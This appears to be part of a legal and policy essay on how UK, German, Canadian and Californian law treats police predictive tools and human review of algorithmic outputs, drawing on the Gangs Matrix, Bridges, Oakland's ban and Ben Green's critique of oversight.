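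The ICO began investigating the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix in October 2017 after Amnesty International raised concerns, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*. In November 2018 the ICO issued an enforcement notice that gave the force six months to comply. The notice applied the Data Protection Act 1998, according to SCL's *Met Police's use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018), but Part 3 of the 2018 Act contains similar principles.

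The ICO's later summary, *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, says the database had a valid purpose but the force used it unlawfully. The force did not properly distinguish victims from offenders, and it shared the data more widely than necessary. OnLondon's *Met Police slammed for multiple and serious failures* reports that the ICO also found that staff applied unclear rules inconsistently and that there had been no effective central governance for several years.

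None of these failings depended on whether officers or software assigned the ratings. Even if a sergeant had checked every rating, a victim's name could still have reached a housing association that didn't need it. Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, was concerned that being listed could damage people's chances of getting a home or a job.

The Metropolitan Police removed 374 people from the Matrix but maintained that it had saved lives, according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. The force later discontinued the database. The general principles therefore changed police practice, but only after the Matrix had run for about six years and a campaign group had complained. People on an intelligence database rarely know enough to complain themselves.

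### Why a human check did not satisfy the equality duty

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, applies to everything a police force does, whether or not it involves personal data. The force must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The leading case on police technology is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020).

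Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The software compared faces in a camera feed with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and deleted the faces that did not match. It may have scanned 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. After a match, two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone approached the person. The lower court called this requirement an important failsafe and rejected the claim.

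The Court of Appeal disagreed, for three reasons. The equality duty concerns the process a force follows, so a check on individual matches was irrelevant. Humans also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers. Most importantly, the check did not address Bridges's complaint, which was that the force had never found out whether its software might be biased.

An operator who looks at one match can reject it if the faces differ. But the operator can't tell from one wrong match that the software makes more mistakes with women than with men, and never sees the people the software failed to match. Only tests across many cases can detect that kind of bias.

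South Wales Police offered evidence from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were wrong, as were 84 of the 102 for women. The court found this insufficient because nobody knew who had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. The software would have wrongly flagged women less often than men if half the crowd were women, but at nearly three times the men's rate if only a fifth were.

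The manufacturer would not release details of the software's training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court thought this understandable but said it did not excuse the police force, because a force cannot delegate its equality duty. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents the case as a ruling on who must test a government algorithm for discrimination. Under the equality duty, the public body that uses the algorithm is the first to bear that responsibility.

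The duty requires reasonable steps, not a particular outcome. The court saw no clear evidence that this software was biased. A force that finds a disparity and considers it rigorously can satisfy the duty and keep using the software, though it might then face a separate discrimination claim.

The court's reasoning applies equally to patrol forecasts. An inspector who checks 20 squares each morning can't tell from one list whether the software sends a disproportionate number of patrols to streets where Black residents live over a year. The force could find out by comparing a year of lists with census data, and by comparing searches inside the squares with searches elsewhere. This is easier than testing facial recognition, because the force can keep every list.

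The Metropolitan Police said it had no comprehensive review of its risk terrain modelling. This did not prove a breach, because the force might have assessed equality separately. But if it had never examined the modelling's effects on different groups, the inspectors' approval of the maps would not help it in court.

### Human rights and judicial review

Bridges also won under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference must be in accordance with the law and proportionate. The Court of Appeal held that using facial recognition was proportionate, since its possible benefits were great and its effect on Bridges was minor. But officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference was not in accordance with the law.

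A ranking of map squares that uses no personal data probably does not interfere with anyone's private life, although officers' actions in those squares can. If a force uses the ranking to decide where to put facial recognition cameras, the ranking is also relevant to whether using the cameras is lawful. It could help the force, because a published rule that cameras go only to the highest-ranked squares would limit officers' discretion over where to put them.

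Ordinary judicial review is available even when a tool uses no personal data and does not interfere with private life. A court can overturn a decision that is irrational, ignores something the force had to consider, or departs from published policy without good reason. A public body must also exercise its own discretion. If a force's policy obliged inspectors to accept every list, residents could argue that the force had unlawfully given up its discretion over patrols. That argument resembles the test of meaningful human involvement, but it does not require a decision about a particular person.

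Such a claim would still be hard to win. Courts give chief constables wide freedom over where to deploy officers, and claimants must act promptly, normally within three months at most. A resident who has never heard of the software is unlikely to meet that deadline.

### The German judgment on data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treats automated analysis as an intrusion in its own right, whatever officers later decide. In February 2023 it ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and search them for connections between people. Police in Hesse had used this power thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its version, according to the court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023).

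The court held that the analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the police include. The analysis may reuse data for a new purpose, and it can produce new knowledge about a person, sometimes close to a full profile. The seriousness of the interference depends on the kinds and amount of data, the method, the risk of error and discrimination, and how hard it is to trace how the software reached its result.

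More serious intrusions require stronger justification. Police may use the most intrusive methods only to protect interests such as life or liberty, and only when there is an "identifiable danger", which requires more than a general expectation of crime. The two laws let police use almost unlimited data and methods without requiring such a danger, so they were unconstitutional.

Both laws already required a case-by-case assessment, but the court still found them unconstitutional because they did not specify what danger had to exist before officers could run a search. An officer could therefore assess a search conscientiously and still carry out one that the constitution forbids. The court also judged the laws by what they permitted, including self-learning systems and predictions about dangerous individuals, rather than by the software the police had at the time.

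Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Police there could use it only if they suspected that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expected similar crimes that would endanger life, physical safety or the security of the state. They also had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from the most intrusive surveillance.

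Place-based forecasts are much easier to justify under this approach. If the law allows a tool only to identify dangerous locations, without producing personal information, police may need only to respect the purposes for which they collected the data. A near-repeat forecast fits that description, but a list that raises a square's rate because a convicted burglar lives there fits it less well.

The judgment does not bind British courts. According to Statewatch's August 2026 article *England and Wales*, the two countries have no specific legal basis for police use of AI, so forces rely on general powers, data protection law and their own policies.

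### The Covenant and the minister's letter

All members of the National Police Chiefs' Council have also endorsed a voluntary agreement, the *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023). Under the covenant, everyone who develops or uses AI in policing should give "due regard" to its principles. These include lawfulness, transparency, explainability and accountability, according to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*.

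During a House of Lords debate on the Crime and Policing Bill on 22 January 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked how far police officers were trained in Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which covers automated decisions. Lord Katz (2026) replied for the government in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter of 10 February that cited the Covenant. He said that Part 3 governs most police processing instead, and that each force's data protection officer is responsible for ensuring that staff receive mandatory training. He did not say in the letter how many officers have had that training or what it covers.

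Katz also referred Clement-Jones to the ICO's police guide, which had gone out of date five days earlier, and said the ICO planned to update its guidance that spring. The ICO's March draft did not include the police version.

According to Katz, the Covenant requires forces to ensure that officers use independent professional judgement and do not accept AI outputs uncritically. This requirement could matter for patrol forecasts because it does not depend on personal data or on a decision about an individual. But the Covenant is not legislation, and no regulator enforces it. A resident could at most argue in judicial review that a force had ignored its own published policy.

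The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, also leaves the decision with chief constables. Its guidance *Governance* calls independent scrutiny "vital" but advisory.

### Police.AI and the registry

In the letter, Katz promised two new safeguards. Police.AI, a national centre, would train officers to question a tool's output. A public registry would list each tool's purpose and risks, what the force had done about those risks, and an accountable officer.

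The centre, now called PoliceAI, formally opened on 10 June 2026 with about 50 staff, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). The Council said a first version of the registry would follow in the autumn, but PoliceAI does not appear to have published it by early December.

The registry may also reveal less than the letter suggested. A government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), says that police leaders had not yet agreed what to disclose and that the policy would probably follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which can protect investigations and commercial interests. The government "expects" chief constables to join and says it will act if they do not, but the factsheet mentions no legal duty to take part.

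It is also unclear whether a simple crime map would count as AI. The factsheet gives a government definition that covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, and a near-repeat model would meet it. The definition used in policing refers to "reproducing or surpassing human intelligence", and a force could say that its map does neither.

All 43 forces in England and Wales signed up in 2023 to an earlier voluntary scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is a common format for publishing details of algorithms. Anna Cardoso of the campaign group Liberty told a London Assembly committee that few had used it, as Enfield Dispatch reported in *Transparency 'really important' as Met Police expands use of AI* (2026). Parliament may now press for more disclosure, since the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation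 of police technology on 25 November.

### Three cases compared

The table compares an English force's legal duties in three situations. The first two involve a significant decision about a named suspect. In the third, the force holds only crime counts for each square. If the force makes the forecast from ordinary crime records, the general Part 3 duties apply to those records too.

| | Solely automated decision | Assisted decision about a person | Patrol forecast without personal data |
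|---|---|---|---|
| Four safeguards for automated decisions | Yes, unless exempt | No | No |
| General Part 3 duties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment under Part 3 | If high risk | If high risk | No |
| Equality duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human rights law | If the decision affects a protected right | If the decision affects a protected right | If police action in the area affects a protected right |
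| Judicial review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who can enforce the duties | ICO, the person affected, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for the equality duty | The same | Residents or campaign groups in court, and the Commission for the equality duty |
| Is the person told about the software? | Yes, about the automated decision, unless exempt | Not automatically, but they can request their data, including any score | No |

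## Which laws and proposals cover assisted decisions?

Canada's federal government applies its rules on automated decisions even when software only assists an official. Santa Cruz and Oakland, in California, restrict crime forecasting software however carefully a human reviews its output. In Britain, MPs proposed banning some predictive tools in 2025, but the ban does not appear to have become law. A police force could not avoid its duties under any of these rules by adding a reviewer, but only the Californian ones clearly cover patrol plans.

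### Canada counts assistance

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated that month, explains that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision and software only gives the officer a score, summary or recommendation along the way.

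If a Canadian federal agency ran the rehabilitation system, and an officer spent half an hour on each suspect before deciding whether to follow the score, the agency would still have to comply with Canada's directive. In Britain, that review would probably make the decision an assisted one, so the suspect would not get the four safeguards.

The agency's duties would depend on how much harm the system could do. Before using it, the agency would have to publish an impact assessment that rated the system at one of four levels, and test the data and the model for unintended bias. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a human had to make the final decision at the top two levels, where the effects on people are serious and hard to reverse. A system at the highest level also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Having a person approve the decisions would not exempt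 the agency from the bias tests.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, also proposed that departments record when humans override a system and use those records to find problems. A British police force that says its officers exercise judgement has no equivalent duty to keep records that would show whether they do.

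The directive would do little for the man an officer searches in one of the inspector's squares. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, probably including the RCMP, Canada's federal police, although the guide doesn't name it. It doesn't apply to city or provincial forces. It covers only administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and related assessments of a "client", meaning a person or business. The guide's examples include opening an investigation into someone's conduct and using facial recognition to select people for extra scrutiny. A list of map squares is not an assessment of a client, and sending a patrol car down a street rarely changes anyone's rights.

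Under the Canadian definition, the inspector's one-minute approval on Monday and careful check on Tuesday would therefore both involve assistance, and both would probably fall outside the directive. It is less clear whether the officer's search would also fall outside it. If the officer looked up the square's rank on a phone while deciding whether to search the man, the software would have supplied information for a decision about him.

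### How much influence should count?

Canada sets no minimum for how much a tool must assist a decision, so its rules could cover a score that an officer reads and then ignores. A narrower law could cover only tools that substantially influence the outcome. The CJEU took a similar approach in SCHUFA when it asked whether lenders drew strongly on a credit score.

That would exempt some harmless tools, but a force would have to measure a tool's influence to find out whether the law applied. The force could compare decisions made with and without the score, but only after officers had used the tool for some time, when it might already have affected hundreds of people.

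A narrower test would also mainly exempt tools that are of little use to police. A force buys software to change some of its decisions, so it gains little from a score that almost never does. Canada's test, whether the software feeds into the decision at all, is easier to apply in advance.

### Santa Cruz and Oakland

Santa Cruz and Oakland, the two Californian cities, instead defined the technology and ignored the human's role. Santa Cruz began piloting predictive policing in 2011, according to the EFF. It suspended the practice in 2017, when officials no longer thought it particularly effective, according to SCL's *Californian city could be the first USA municipality to ban predictive policing* (2020). In June 2020 the council voted unanimously to prohibit it, making Santa Cruz the first US city to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban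 predictive policing* (2020). Oakland followed in January 2021.

The table compares Santa Cruz's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) with Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021).

| | Santa Cruz | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Software used to predict information or trends about crime, including where it happens, who commits it and whom it affects | Algorithms that use existing data to predict high-risk places or times, or people or groups likely to be connected to a crime |
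| Maps of past crime | No exclusion | Excluded, if the software does nothing more |
| Council approval | Possible, if the council finds that research supports the tool, that it protects civil rights and that it will not perpetuate bias | No provision for it |
| Who can sue | Anyone the violation injures, after giving the city 90 days to correct it | Anyone, for a court order; people subjected to the technology can also claim damages |

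Santa Cruz's rule works more like a licence that the council can refuse, although it is often called a ban. Oakland chose a firmer rule, and its chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, wanted "a flat-out ban" so that the city would not have to repeat the debate for each new purchase, according to Wood's article *Predictive policing* on the news site StateScoop.

In Oakland, the inspector's list would be unlawful on both mornings. The prohibition also covers information that the software produces, so the city could not use forecasts that another organisation had run for it. The man searched in a forecast square could ask a court to enforce the prohibition without proving that the list was a decision about him. That question might matter if he sought damages, because he would have to show that he had been "subjected to" the technology.

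### The line between a map and a forecast

Oakland's ban excludes algorithms "used solely to visualize, chart, or map past criminal activity", such as those that produce heat maps. The municipal code of nearby Sebastopol uses the same wording. The exclusion addresses the objection that a broad ban would cover pin maps, which police have long used.

The exclusion fits awkwardly with the reason for the ban. A report to Oakland City Council (2021) described a feedback loop in which police record more crime where they already patrol, and the algorithm then sends them back to the same places. An inspector using a heat map can create the same loop. In the earlier invented example, the near-repeat model moved a quiet square above a busier one the day after a burglary. A heat map of the past year would still show more crime in the busier square.

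Oakland's inspector therefore loses the short-term warning that the model adds but keeps the long-term pattern, which may partly reflect earlier patrols. The ordinance also describes predictive tools too narrowly, as using arrest data, whereas PredPol used reports of crimes. The feedback argument is weaker for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug offences, which officers mostly find by looking.

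A city with Oakland's rule could probably use a map like the Home Office's, which shows existing knife crime hotspots. Its planned successor, which is meant to predict crime, would be unlawful there, even if both maps led officers to mostly the same streets.

Santa Cruz's definition has the opposite problem, because it doesn't exclude simple tools and even covers predictions about crime "in the past". An analyst who used a spreadsheet to estimate this December's burglaries by averaging the last three Decembers would arguably need a council resolution, and the council would have to find that peer-reviewed research supported the spreadsheet.

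Canada deals with this problem better. Its guide excludes software that merely automates calculations, such as working out a cost from published prices. A near-repeat model would not qualify for this exclusion, because it estimates where crime will happen, a judgement an analyst would otherwise make. But the directive's duties increase with the likely harm, so if it did cover patrol plans, it could impose light duties on a simple forecast and much heavier ones on a suspect's risk score.

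Wide definitions can also cover programmes that police think are working. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC Aug 6 Meeting Packet* records a senior officer's warning, during debate over the wording, that a ban could affect Ceasefire, a programme that uses data to identify the people most likely to be involved in violence. The officer said Ceasefire had significantly reduced violent crime in the city. The ordinance as adopted bars an algorithm from identifying those people, but its definition does not stop staff from doing so by hand from the same records.

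### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, gives the fullest argument for moving away from human review. His 2022 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts into three groups. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including ten about American risk assessment tools, emphasised that officials must keep their discretion. Seven required human input to be meaningful.

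He argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial tools, because courts and police forces usually have a person make the final decision. Human discretion often makes matters worse. American judges frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London overestimated the accuracy of facial recognition matches threefold.

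Green also doubts each of the safeguards that are supposed to make oversight meaningful. People who can overrule an algorithm often do so at the wrong times. Explanations can increase their trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Telling people to consider everything relevant may not help either, because seeing a risk score makes them give more weight to risk without noticing. He thinks the task itself is part of the problem, because agencies adopt software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

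His second objection is that oversight protects the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the city's police chief and the companies that made the system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigation was poor but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use the system. In the patrol example, the inspector who approved the list would be the natural person to blame for a bad search, although senior officers had bought the software and decided how long the inspector had to check the list.

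The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a judge's use of a score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing Eric Loomis, partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green points out that the tool has a purpose only if it can change sentences, and that its use then needs a better justification than the judge's freedom to ignore it.

### Testing the reviewer as well as the software

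Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to show that the software was trustworthy and suited to the decision, and that people could oversee it as planned. It would test the software and its reviewers together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with staff, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green uses Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model for cities, because departments there need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

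Green also considers how much discretion a decision needs. He would leave it mainly to an algorithm if it needed little discretion and the algorithm was trustworthy, and entirely to people if it needed a lot and the algorithm was not. In cases between these, people would decide alone unless research showed that the software helped them. Estimating where burglaries will happen needs little discretion. Deciding how many officers to send needs more, because the force has to weigh burglaries against the effect of repeated stops on residents. Most forces would not reach these questions under Green's proposal, because he includes predictive policing among the uses that governments should ban outright.

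A legislature that rejected the ban could still adopt the test. In Maidstone, the software's squares contained 9.8% of crimes. To find out what an inspector's review adds, the force would also have to measure the share of crimes in the squares after the inspector had edited the list. The review would have improved the forecast if the edited squares contained 11% of crimes, and made it worse if they contained 8%. In the second case, the force would need another reason to keep the review, such as fewer pointless searches. Mohler and colleagues, who ran the best trial of PredPol's method, did not test a list that a commander had revised.

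Green's test is good because it would replace arguments about job descriptions with evidence. But a small force might struggle to run a laboratory experiment with its own inspectors, and a result from one force may not hold in another, as the comparison of German and Dutch police suggested.

### Is imperfect discretion still worth having?

Green's case is strongest if the purpose of review is to correct errors, but review has other purposes, some of which he describes himself. Officials who deal with the public have to apply general policies to unforeseen circumstances. He also cites Reuben Binns's argument that treating people as individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. A suspect who tells a custody sergeant that he has just found a job has been heard, even if sergeants as a group predict reoffending no better than the software.

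This is a good reason to keep a human in decisions about named people, but it gives little support for human review of patrol plans, because the inspector never meets the residents of a square and can't hear from them. Reviewing those plans has to be justified mainly by improving them or showing who is responsible for them.

The evidence is also more mixed than Green's conclusion. He acknowledges that staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of its errors. Human reviewers of airline passenger data rejected at least five of every six automated matches. Those reviewers could check each match against other information, and an inspector who can see the crimes used to flag a square is in a similar position. But the officers in the London study could also compare an image with a face, so access to evidence is not enough to ensure that people catch errors.

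Making unaided human judgement the default also means that it goes untested. The Kent analyst's squares contained less crime than the software's, yet nobody would have asked the analyst to pass an experiment before starting work. Green replies to part of this objection that refusing an algorithm need not mean keeping everything else the same. A fairer rule would also require a force to test its existing way of choosing streets.

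### The ban that MPs proposed

Britain came closest to a Californian rule with a proposed amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill in June 2025. Green Party MP Siân Berry tabled it with the support of eight others, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ban on predictive policing*. It would have stopped police in England and Wales from using automated decisions, profiling or AI to assess how likely people or groups were to commit offences.

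Berry's ban would have gone further than the one in the EU's AI Act. The quoted wording did not include "solely", so a police force could not have avoided the ban by adding evidence about a crime to a profile. The ban also covered predictions based on a person's location or past criminal behaviour. It would have made Durham's HART tool unlawful, however carefully custody officers considered its scores.

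The amendment's effect on patrols is harder to judge. It would probably have covered a list that raised a square's rate because a convicted burglar lived there, since that list used her record to predict crime. A near-repeat list doesn't profile anyone, though a lawyer could argue that it still relies on past criminal behaviour, because every recorded burglary is somebody's crime. But the amendment was mostly about assessing people, and a court might well have read it that way.

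Berry argued that better accuracy would not solve the problem, because the tools infringe privacy and the presumption of innocence "at their heart". This objection is strong when a tool scores someone whom police do not suspect of anything, but weaker when it sends a patrol car to a public road, because nobody is being accused.

A second amendment from Berry proposed safeguards instead of a ban, including more transparency and a right for people to ask for human involvement in any police decision about them. It would have helped a suspect when a sergeant relied on a score without thinking, but it would not have helped the man in the forecast square until an officer decided to search him.

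The bill has since become the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, apparently without the ban Berry wanted. The government has continued to fund a national map to predict crime, which also suggests that the ban did not pass.

### A ban or a named person

Campaigners disagree about what should replace the present law. Amnesty International UK wants a ban on both geographic and individual tools, which it says racially profile people and put entire areas under mass surveillance. In July 2024, a wider coalition asked the incoming Labour government for an outright ban, Computer Weekly reported.

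Liberty's *Predictive policing* calls for binding rules. Police would have to be open about their tools, commission independent testing before using them and stop using any that proved unsafe or discriminatory. Every AI-assisted decision would have "a named, accountable human behind it", and anyone affected would have a right to be told and to challenge it.

Bristol's experience supports testing predictive models before they are used. Liberty says that police models there drew on data about more than 90% of the population, and that the city council used two of them to assess children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. The council quietly stopped after staff called the models "not fit for operational use". Staff did eventually identify the problem, but an independent test could have found it before the models were used to score children.

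The demand for a named human could produce the scapegoat that Green describes if the person named is the inspector. It would work better if the force also had to name the senior officer who chose the software and set the conditions for reviewing it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and says responsibility should rest with whoever can best prevent the harm.

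Liberty's proposed right to be told would be as hard to apply to patrols as the existing safeguards are. Publishing the method and a yearly breakdown of where the patrols went would be more practical than notifying individuals.

Liberty wants PoliceAI to enforce its standards as an independent regulator. But PoliceAI's job includes rolling AI out to every force, and a body that promotes a tool is badly placed to ban it. As part of its police reforms, the government has proposed that a new National Police Service buy technology for all forces, and the Home Affairs Committee will examine this plan in its inquiry. If that service chose the forecasting software for all 43 forces, Parliament could require it to publish one justification and one set of tests before any inspector received a list.
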